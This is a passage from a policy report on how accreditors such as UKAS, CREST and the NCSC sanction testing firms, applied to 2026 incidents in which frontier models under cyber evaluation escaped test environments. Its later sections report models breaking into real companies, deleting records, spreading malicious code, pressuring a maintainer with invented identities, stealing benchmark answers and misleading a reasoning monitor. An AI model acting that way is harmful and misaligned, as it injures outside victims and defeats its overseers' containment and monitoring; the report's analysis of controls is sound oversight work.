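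UKAS says an accredited body that disagrees with a decision can use a two-stage appeal. Otherwise, it must correct the fault. UKAS expects most suspended organisations to regain their status within three months, and allows up to nine in exceptional circumstances. A body that still hasn't fixed the problem normally loses its accreditation. UKAS can also withdraw accreditation if senior management lacks integrity, a problem that better training or a new grader would not fix.

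Reports the laboratory issued before the suspension normally stand. This is reasonable when the fault is recent or administrative, but a faulty grader may have distorted every result since the laboratory began using it. ISO/IEC 17025 separately requires a laboratory that finds faulty work to consider its effect on earlier results and, where necessary, to notify customers and recall the work. The laboratory makes that judgement itself, when it badly wants to keep its customers. An AI scheme should ask for a list of the affected reports before it lifts a suspension, and check some of the reports the laboratory left off.

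### Suspensions in 2026

The suspension of the British Board of Agrément (BBA), which certifies construction products, was much less orderly. BBA changed its corporate structure in 2025 and asked UKAS to transfer its accreditations to a new company. According to BBA (2026), UKAS's assessors recommended the transfer in September, but UKAS refused it on 8 December. BBA appealed on 8 January 2026 and lost on 6 February. After an unannounced assessment that month, UKAS suspended all of BBA's accreditations, and BBA appealed again on 16 March.

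From 26 February, the suspension barred BBA from accredited inspection, laboratory testing, and certification of products and management systems (Building Engineer, *UK accreditation body suspends BBA status following corporate changes*, 2026). BBA said the decision did not reflect concerns about its technical competence.

BBA complains that the same assessment team carried out both reviews, and that its structure did not change between them. This is only BBA's side of the dispute, and UKAS's confidentiality agreements with its customers probably limit how fully it can reply. The December refusal is understandable because ISO/IEC 17011 requires people outside the assessment to make the decision, precisely so that they can overrule the assessors. The timing is more worrying for a small AI testing firm. A month is quick for an appeal by legal standards, but a firm that can't do accredited work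 in the meantime may lose a large contract before it wins the appeal.

Two certifiers had narrower suspensions. On 28 May, UKAS suspended APHC (2026), which certifies plumbing and heating contractors. APHC had to stop taking on new contractors and making surveillance visits, and it offered installers with imminent deadlines a transfer to another certification body. In July, TWI Certification announced in *Temporary Suspension of ISO / IEC 17024 UKAS Accreditation* (2026) that it could not issue UKAS-accredited personal certificates until UKAS lifted its suspension. TWI attributed the suspension to "verification matters" and put its certification decisions on hold.

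These cases show that UKAS is willing to suspend established organisations, including those that certify people, though it doesn't do so often. The public version of UKAS's *Sanctions* lists five imposed total suspensions and two imposed total withdrawals for July to September 2026, with one testing laboratory in each group. If UKAS accredits about 3,000 organisations, five total suspensions a quarter would affect fewer than 1% of them each year. Partial suspensions would add to this.

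A low rate could mean that the threat works, that accredited bodies would have behaved well anyway, or that UKAS misses a lot of bad work. The counts can't distinguish between these. A better test would be to compare errors in accredited and unaccredited laboratories, or in the same laboratories before and after an accreditor increased its unannounced visits.

### How CREST handles complaints

CREST's chief executive cited its complaints and disciplinary processes as a reason to trust its accreditation for AI-enabled penetration testing. In its *Complaints Handling Process* (2025), version 13 of its rules for companies, CREST promises to acknowledge complaints within three working days and expects to deal with most of them within eight weeks. The head of governance and legal investigates, and the chief executive oversees the investigation.

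The client makes a formal complaint, and both the client and the accused firm must agree to the procedure. CREST can demand documents and interview the firm's staff. It sends the firm its initial view, considers the reply, and agrees on corrective actions and deadlines with the firm. It can also ask outside experts, whom the firm must approve, to review its recommendations.

Some negotiation makes sense because a firm is more likely to carry out corrections it has accepted. It makes less sense when the firm is likely to be removed, because the firm then has a strong incentive to delay. CREST sets out no procedure for a firm that refuses to agree, but it has some leverage because members sign a binding code of conduct and resubmit their policies every year, according to its *Company Complaints Handing Process*.

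Three other limits matter for AI testing:

- Complaints can come from a client, a potential client or CREST itself. A stranger whose systems an AI agent attacked during a test would have to persuade CREST to open a case.
- CREST is unlikely to reach a final decision while related legal proceedings are pending. A serious AI incident may well lead to a lawsuit, so the worst cases could take the longest.
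- The process excludes firms on CREST's Pathway and Pathway+ routes. Their clients must take complaints to the firm, though CREST considers feedback when it reviews the firm's progress.

CREST can suspend or remove a firm, and the firm can appeal to CREST's International Council. The senior managers who made the original decision take no part in the appeal. CREST's *Complaints Process* (2021) also barred anyone previously involved in the subject of a complaint from making, reviewing or approving the decision, but the later version 13 has no such clause. CREST should restore it, because without it an official who approved a firm's application could also judge whether the firm deserved its status.

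### Individual testers and CHECK firms

CREST can revoke a tester's qualification through a similar procedure. Its *Complaints Handling Process (Individuals)* (2025) gives the tester a chance to respond and a right of appeal to the same council. Under its *Code of Conduct Exam Candidates* (2024), testers who work for a member company on an accredited service are accountable for their own actions and must follow the company's procedures.

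Revocation may not end a tester's work, because CREST doesn't require consultants to hold its certificates. A company could apparently keep using a tester whose certificate CREST had revoked, unless CREST objected or a client had specifically asked for certified testers. An AI scheme that registered individuals would need to tell employers when it revoked someone's registration and state what work that person could still do.

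The NCSC oversees CHECK firms more directly. It samples their work at random throughout the year, according to its *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024), and may exclude a firm because of background security checks. Firms must meet the CHECK standard at all times. They must also perform CHECK tests regularly, a rule that would suit a fast-moving field. The current standard has no removal procedure of its own and refers firms to a separate agreement with the NCSC.

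The NCSC's *Service Provision Guidelines*, an older, undated document, shows how removal used to work. When the NCSC had concerns about a firm, it told the firm and could then monitor it more closely. It could end the contract of a firm that withheld test reports or refused to let the NCSC observe its work. A firm that lost its last qualified team leader went from "Green Light" to "Red Light" and could not perform CHECK tests until it had another.

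The last rule suits AI testing because enforcing it only requires checking whether the firm has a qualified leader, not proving misconduct or judging the quality of a report. A scheme could likewise pause a firm's status for biological testing when its last biologist leaves.

| | UKAS | CREST | CHECK |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it finds problems | Complaints, surveillance and unannounced assessments | Complaints and yearly review of policies | Random samples of work and customer feedback |
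| Who investigates a firm | UKAS's assessors | CREST's own managers | The NCSC |
| What buyers can learn | Names, standards and dates on a public list | The complainant gets a summary; CREST decides whether to tell others about a removal | The NCSC keeps the results of its sampling confidential |
| How a firm can object | Two-stage appeal | Appeal to the International Council | Dispute resolution, under the older rules |

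### The NCC Group case

CREST's best-known disciplinary case involved one of its largest members, the British security company NCC Group. In August 2020, someone posted hundreds of files online, including material about CREST's practical exams for senior testers. According to Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data*, one file offered a "clone of the app exam so u can pass 1st time". PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal* (2021) reports that investigators never established who posted the files.

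CREST appointed an investigator from outside the security industry, who interviewed 22 people in confidence. About 400 files were involved, and 25 of them were a concern (Muncaster, 2021, *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal*). The chair of CREST's British branch, also a director at NCC Group, stood aside from the case. But the panel that considered the findings and made recommendations came from CREST's elected executive, whose members were NCC Group's industry peers.

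In August 2021 CREST found that NCC Group employees and candidates had broken CREST's code and their non-disclosure agreements on two occasions between 2012 and 2014. It held NCC Group "vicariously responsible" as their employer. CREST decided that the breaches did not meet the threshold for expulsion and required NCC Group to improve its security and processes. NCC Group (2021) accepted the requirements and stressed that CREST had found no evidence that the company knew about the activity or that any candidate gained an unfair advantage.

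CREST also conceded that its non-disclosure agreements had confused companies and candidates about what they were allowed to do, and promised to rewrite them, according to The Register's *Slap on wrist for NCC Group over CREST exam-cheating scandal* (2021). It began asking member companies to make declarations about their training material.

The outcome was defensible, because expelling a company for what a few employees did at least six years earlier, apparently without its knowledge, would have been harsh. Panel members who worked for competitors might have gained from expelling NCC Group, so it isn't obvious whether their interests favoured leniency. But The Register quotes an anonymous security worker who couldn't imagine CREST ejecting one of its biggest backers. CREST's president at the time replied that every member paid the same fee. That removes one reason to favour a large company,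 but a company that enters many more candidates for CREST's examinations than its competitors still matters more to CREST.

CREST declined to publish the investigator's report, which made the doubts harder to settle. It said it had promised confidentiality to the people who contributed, in a statement quoted in The Register's *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet* (2021). Witnesses may well have needed that promise, but CREST could have protected them and still published a version that summarised the evidence and removed names, as it partly did in its final statement.

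Detection was the weakest part of the process. CREST learned of the breaches only because someone put the files online, and the investigation then took a year.

### Penalties short of removal

An accreditor whose only sanction is expulsion will often do nothing, because most faults don't deserve expulsion. Several security schemes have steps short of that. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, has used three stages for the outside firms that assess those services: consultation, remediation and revocation. The Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council can also place the companies that audit card security in remediation before revoking their status. In remediation, a firm keeps working while it fixes its faults under closer supervision.

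IASME, which runs the Cyber Essentials scheme for the British government, keeps a watch list of individual assessors and can suspend them or require them to retrain. It audits about 2% of assessments, some before it issues the certificate and some after (IASME, 2026).

An AI scheme could first check every report from a firm on its watch list, then suspend the firm's accreditation only for the type of testing that had gone wrong. This would hurt clients less than a total suspension. It would also make the threat of suspension more believable, since firms know that an accreditor is reluctant to impose a widely disruptive penalty.

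### Catching bad work

No penalty will deter a firm that doesn't expect to get caught. If IASME chose assessments to audit at random, then at its audit rate an assessor who did ten careless assessments would have about an 18% chance of having at least one checked. The chance would pass 50% at 35 careless assessments.

A low audit rate can still deter careless work if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a testing firm saves £20,000 by leaving out a week of attacks on a client's model. If the accreditor audits 2% of tests, and half of those audits would catch the omission and end in withdrawal, the firm has a 1% chance of losing its status. On average, it would profit from skipping the week unless its status is worth more than £2 million. If the accreditor audits 20% of tests, that threshold falls to £200,000. A scheme shouldn't depend on testers' honesty, even though many are honest and wouldn't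 make this calculation.

Audits of AI red teaming would probably catch fewer than half of such omissions if the auditor only read reports. Logs would help a lot, because a firm that attacks a model leaves a record of every prompt and reply, often on both its own systems and the developer's. An accreditor that compared the two records could see how many attacks the firm tried, when it stopped, and whether it left failed attempts out of its success rate. Many traditional inspections are harder to check because the inspector leaves few traces. A voluntary scheme could make access to the logs a condition of membership, much as CHECK does with reports.

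The accreditor could not tell from logs whether a better team would have tried something cleverer, so it would still need a second team to repeat some tests.

### Who decides

A voluntary scheme for AI testers would have trouble finding disciplinary panel members who both understand the work and have no stake in the result. The field is so small that an expert might compete with the accused firm, be a former colleague of its staff, or hope to work there.

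The NCC Group case suggests that having an outsider establish the facts is a partial solution. A scheme could go further and give outsiders a majority on the panel, where AI testers would explain technical evidence but not vote on the penalty. That costs more than a committee of members, but cases should be rare. The scheme should also publish how much of its income comes from its largest members, because even if all members pay equal fees, it could depend on one company for most of its training or examination business.

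### What the public learns

Publicising a sanction warns buyers and damages the firm's reputation. UKAS does so better than CREST or the NCSC. Its *Organisations under sanction* (2026) lists sanctioned bodies by name every week. For example, it shows that Structural Investigation Services Limited, a testing company, lost its accreditation on 6 October 2026.

The list of withdrawals goes back only twelve months and doesn't give reasons, so a buyer can't tell from it whether a laboratory invented results or failed to correct its paperwork in time. Accreditation bodies have also been unsure how much they must publish. European Accreditation's *Question 4.26 Information publicly available* records a question about whether ISO/IEC 17011 requires them to announce partial suspensions, or suspensions unrelated to any failure to meet requirements.

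An AI scheme could easily improve on this by explaining each sanction in one sentence, such as "reported success rates that its logs did not support". It should keep the entry for as long as developers and buyers might rely on the firm's reports. It can leave out the details of a client's weaknesses for confidentiality, but it should still disclose that the firm lost its status.

### What a firm loses

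The biggest weakness of a voluntary scheme is that a firm can leave it and keep working. BBA's suspension mattered because BBA could no longer offer the accredited services its customers wanted. An AI testing firm that lost a voluntary accreditation would have to remove the logo from its website but might keep all its clients.

The effect of losing accreditation would also depend on the firm's reputation. A new company with no public record may need accreditation to win its first clients. METR already has a reputation among AI developers and would probably keep most of its work without accreditation. The threat would therefore be weakest against some of the organisations whose tests matter most, although they may also care more about their reputations.

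A regulator or large buyer can make a voluntary status valuable without a new law. NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* describes a scheme developed for central government, other public bodies and critical infrastructure, so a firm that loses CHECK status can lose access to those customers. The Civil Aviation Authority uses CREST-accredited suppliers for cyber audits of aviation organisations. Audits that don't follow its implementation rules may lead to enforcement action (CREST, 2022).

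Developers and insurers could do something similar by writing accreditation into their contracts. A contract could let the client end the work if the tester loses its status, and require the tester to pay for repeating any affected test. Clients can already halt tests on their own, as some did in 2026, but they usually act to protect themselves and may have no reason to warn the tester's other customers. Laws such as California's ban on unregistered auditors will eventually have a stronger effect on the audits they cover.

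### Having someone else to hire

The more valuable an accreditation becomes, the more its withdrawal hurts clients as well as the tester. APHC could send installers with urgent deadlines to another certification body because another one existed. When Singapore accredited its first five AI testing firms, withdrawing one firm's status would have removed a fifth of the accredited firms, and might have left none in a specialism such as biological testing.

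An accreditor will hesitate to suspend a testing firm if few others can replace it, and a firm that knows this has less reason to fear suspension. Accrediting more firms is part of the solution, but lowering the standard to do so would defeat the purpose. A scheme could also arrange for a second firm to take over unfinished work, and let a suspended firm's specialists work temporarily under another firm's supervision. Developers would have to agree in advance to give the replacement the same access, because even a competent firm is little use if it must spend three months negotiating access to the model.

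## What the test failures of 2026 show about accreditation

In 2026, four leading AI developers relied on the same firm, Irregular, for some of their hacking tests. A mistake in Irregular's test environments let models from all four break into real organisations. Irregular builds simulated company networks and measures how well a model can attack them. The models should have stayed inside the simulation, but some of the machines they worked from had an open internet connection.

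An outside assessor should catch a fault like an open connection, so these breaches seem to be a good argument for accreditation. Two other failures that summer, one in OpenAI's own evaluation and one at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), support it less clearly.

### The breaches in Irregular's environments

The earliest known breach dates from January 2026, when an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got into outside systems during a test. Other Anthropic models did the same from April onwards, and Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May.

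Anthropic found its own incidents only because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching its records on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and had identified three incidents by 24 July. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. When it published its findings on 30 July, it had reached only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

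OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular told the company about a similar breach on 29 July. OpenAI made the breach public on 4 August, and Meta disclosed its own case the same week. Google confirmed the Gemini breaches on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them.

In one of Irregular's scenarios, the invented target company's name matched a real website's domain. Irregular says it normally checks for such overlaps but missed this one. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online and attacked it. Anthropic's other July cases did not depend on the shared name. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, and an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one.

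| Organisation | Went public | What it disclosed | What it withheld or left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July and 9 September | Four incidents in seven runs, the models, the missing controls and one transcript | Victims' names and most transcripts |
| OpenAI | 4 August | A model exploited a real website and used credentials it found | Which model, how many runs and when |
| Meta | Early August | Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a weakness in an outside company | The company's name and a full incident report |
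| Irregular | August | The causes, a rough failure rate and its repairs | Names of customers and victims, and the number of breaches |
| Google | 18 September | Gemini entered three companies in May and stopped each time | Victims' names |

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic says its three July incidents involved three different scenarios. If Anthropic is right, a better check on company names would have prevented only some of the breaches, while closing the internet connection would have prevented all of them.

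Anthropic also revised its account of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had apparently believed that everything they attacked was simulated. In September it said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' statements. It now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also reported in September that Opus 4.7 had deleted the real company's records, which it had not mentioned in July.

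Google said it had no need to announce its case because its safety checks had worked, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). That is a weak reason, because even if Gemini behaved well once it recognised its mistake, Irregular's containment had failed, and Irregular's potential clients would have wanted to know.

An accreditor would also want to know who was supposed to read the network logs. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complains in a letter of 2 September that Anthropic had not answered this question when he asked it in August. The Record reports criticism that Irregular's post disclosed less than UK AISI did about its own failure.

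### Failures in-house and in government

OpenAI's evaluation environment had no direct internet access. As ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* recounts, the models found a previously unknown flaw in software that supplied the environment with code packages. They used the flaw to reach an online machine, then broke into Hugging Face and took the evaluation's answers from its database. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself.

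If assessors had asked whether OpenAI had isolated its test network, OpenAI would have truthfully answered yes. They might have learned more by asking how staff reported strange behaviour. In a report cited in Casar's letter, OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team saw unauthorised communication by the models in late May, but nobody escalated it.

UK AISI's failure began on 25 July, during a comparison of two simulated networks. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Nine of those 10 runs used Mythos 5, which UK AISI tested in 43 runs overall. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

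On 28 July, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped every run within about an hour. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it was too slow to revisit that judgement as models improved. It had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. In some runs, a badly written prompt also made the task appear impossible unless the agent went out of bounds.

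Official status would not have made UK AISI's runs safer. It is the sort of body a government would authorise to test frontier models, and it had already published guidance on containing them.

### The missing controls and the existing standards

Four controls failed or were missing in Irregular's tests: network isolation, checks on target names, monitoring of runs, and prompt incident reporting. In the table, "implied" means an assessor could reasonably derive the control from a broader rule. The last column relies on CREST's public descriptions of its standard.

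| Control | CHECK | ISO/IEC 17025 | CREST's Security Testing of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Implied: tester and customer agree which systems to attack | Implied: outside influences must not distort results | Implied at most, under testing methods |
| Target naming | Implied for real targets, which the customer confirms; absent for invented ones | Absent | Absent |
| Live monitoring | Implied: a named leader answers for the team's behaviour | Absent: supervision concerns staff, not the item they test | Implied at most, under quality controls |
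| Incident reporting | Implied: the NCSC can obtain the test report | Required towards customers if faulty work affects their results; absent towards strangers | Absent |

The only firm requirement in the table would have protected Irregular's customers, not the companies that their models attacked.

These gaps have a common cause. None of the three standards seems to have been written for tests in which the item under examination is also the attacker, as it was in Irregular's. In a penetration test, the rules control the people who attack a client's system. In a laboratory, staff examine an item that normally stays where they put it. CREST's standard may not apply to Irregular's tests at all, since Irregular was measuring what models can do.

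ISO/IEC 17025 could still have helped indirectly. Its version for security laboratories requires isolated test networks, which would also have kept the models in. The rule was originally meant to protect test results, and a case at another testing firm, Frontier Security, shows why. According to ComplexDiscovery, Frontier left the code-sharing site GitHub reachable during a test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and the model copied the answers from there instead of solving the task.

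### Whether a periodic audit would have found the fault

An assessor who only read old test records would probably have missed the breaches. Anthropic's July search found six bad runs among 141,006. An assessor reading 1,000 of those records at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six, and would have needed to read about 15,400 for an even chance. The records are also long, and Irregular says the trouble usually began hundreds of steps into a run, in logs already full of behaviour that looks like an attack because attacking is the model's task.

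Anthropic knew what it was looking for, but its first search still missed the January breach, which it found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case of similar severity. An accreditor could not repeat that work on a surveillance visit.

The open connection would have been much easier to check for than the breaches. An assessor could try to load an outside website from a test machine, which takes a minute and doesn't depend on a model doing something rare. But the assessor would have to choose the right machine, and if three of a firm's 50 test environments had an open connection, trying five at random would give about a 28% chance of finding one. The visit would also have to take place while the fault existed. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete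 an evaluation and varies the settings between experiments, so a pass in March may be weak evidence about the configuration used in June.

The best solution is to require the firm to check internet access before every evaluation and keep a record. The accreditor then only has to look for missing records. If a firm never did the check, an assessor who asked for ten records would find out immediately. An annual audit is quite good at catching a habit of skipping a required step, although it is bad at catching a rare accident. Anthropic concedes that carefully checking internet access before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

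The same audit would have helped less in the other two cases. UK AISI would have told the assessor that its internet connection was deliberate and that such choices are common practice in frontier AI evaluations, as its report says. At OpenAI, the assessor would have found no direct connection and could not have known about a flaw that nobody had yet discovered.

Accreditation might well have prevented the Irregular breaches if the scheme had required providers to check connections and had enforced that rule. It would probably not have prevented the other two. A rule on incident reporting might have been the most valuable. If someone had noticed and reported the January breach, Irregular could have closed the connection before the models attacked anyone else.

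### Who stopped the tests

Customers and testers made all the decisions to halt evaluations. Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations within a day of starting its search. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that external tests of unreleased models had resumed by 31 August, under new conditions. Irregular disabled the affected evaluation. According to a source in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), it also cut off internet access for every model it tests until it has a new process for containing them.

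No accreditor or regulator appears to have had the power to suspend Irregular from this work. Neither CREST nor Singapore had yet accredited any firm to test AI systems, and the duties in the California and Illinois laws had not taken effect. ComplexDiscovery describes American federal policy on private evaluation environments as voluntary, and notes that the June 2026 executive order on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing for their development or release. The victims could presumably sue, but a court would rule long after the damage was done.

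Anthropic acted roughly as an accreditor would when it suspended the work, set conditions and lifted the suspension. It also acted faster than an accreditor could have, since an accreditor would normally need a complaint and an investigation first. But its decision applied only to tests of its own models. Anthropic had not checked the connection or watched the runs closely either, so it was partly responsible for the fault and was not a neutral judge of when its supplier was fit to start again.

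### Four developers and one supplier

Developers had used Irregular for years before the breaches. Irregular's *A Frontier Fortnight* lists work on OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 models, and on Anthropic's models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This concentration of work is understandable, because few firms can build a convincing simulated company and most developers are reluctant to give an unprotected model to a firm they don't know.

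One fault exposed four developers at once, so The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the breaches as a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than as separate model failures. This is mostly right, though Anthropic's September findings suggest that the models' behavior also contributed. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

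The breaches affected too few runs to distort anyone's test scores much, but a less visible fault could do more damage. If a shared supplier mistakenly made many of its tasks impossible, all of its customers would underestimate what their models can do, and their results would seem to confirm each other. They might notice the problem if a second firm also tested their models.

Sharing a supplier can also help news of a fault spread quickly. Irregular informed OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, and says it told all the affected developers in late July. Before then, each developer could see only its own runs, and only Irregular was in a position to see everyone's. An accreditor should therefore pay particular attention to the logs of a firm with several large customers, and require the firm to warn all of them when it finds a fault in one customer's tests.

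Accreditation could easily make the concentration worse. If only two or three firms were accredited, cautious developers would all choose among them.

### A need for accreditation or for better engineering rules

Experts disagreed about how basic the mistake was. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping models off the internet during tests is a matter of "basic control measures". If so, the industry already knew what to do and lacked only someone to check that testers did it. Matt Fredrikson, whose company Gray Swan also tests models before release, said that a tester could follow every best practice and would probably still need new ones. If he is right, an accreditor in early 2026 would have been checking firms against inadequate standards.

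Mittelsteadt is right about Irregular, and Fredrikson is right about the other two cases. Fredrikson has an interest in his view because it is more favorable to testing firms, but UK AISI's experience supports him, since it followed common practice that was out of date. Irregular takes a position between the two, and thinks better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents like its own but may not be enough for stronger models.

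The most detailed new rules come from Anthropic, which has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them:

- Tests run without internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before each evaluation.
- The model first tries to break out of the test environment, under close human supervision, and must stop and report if it succeeds.
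- The tester confirms that the task has a solution, because agents tend to look elsewhere when it doesn't.
- The prompt tells the model what it may attack and where it may not go, in the form of instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", which may be false.
- A monitor watches the run as it happens, alerts a person and ends the exercise if the model goes out of bounds.

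An accreditor could adopt most of this list almost unchanged. The list would have addressed the open connection at Irregular and the vague prompts at UK AISI, and supervised attempts to break out might have exposed the flaw in OpenAI's environment. At present, though, these are one customer's conditions, and a firm with several large customers could end up with a different set of rules for each. Anthropic has promised more rigorous checks on its suppliers but has not said who will carry them out.

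The monitoring rule should also require the assessor to stage a breach and check whether the monitor raises an alert. Anthropic tested several kinds of monitor on the records of its July incidents. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but one that reviews the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it treated the model's claim that everything was simulated as true. A firm using only that monitor could truthfully tell an assessor that it monitors every run, yet still miss a similar case.

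Anthropic's published list doesn't cover two of the controls that failed at Irregular. It has no rule about invented company names, which Irregular plans to recheck before each run because people register new domains all the time. It also sets no deadline for telling victims or other customers about a breach. OpenAI has promised to review its rules for outside testers, including how they report incidents. UK AISI told OpenAI about its incident six days after detecting it, which may be reasonable for a complicated investigation, but there is no rule to judge it against.

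Officials have so far mostly asked questions rather than gained new powers. Casar asked Anthropic for fuller answers by 15 September, and other members of Congress have worked on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. METR's investigation is the closest thing to an independent inquiry into the Irregular breaches. Anthropic agreed to give METR access for an initial eight weeks to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. METR is well qualified, but it is investigating at Anthropic's invitation and could not have demanded access.
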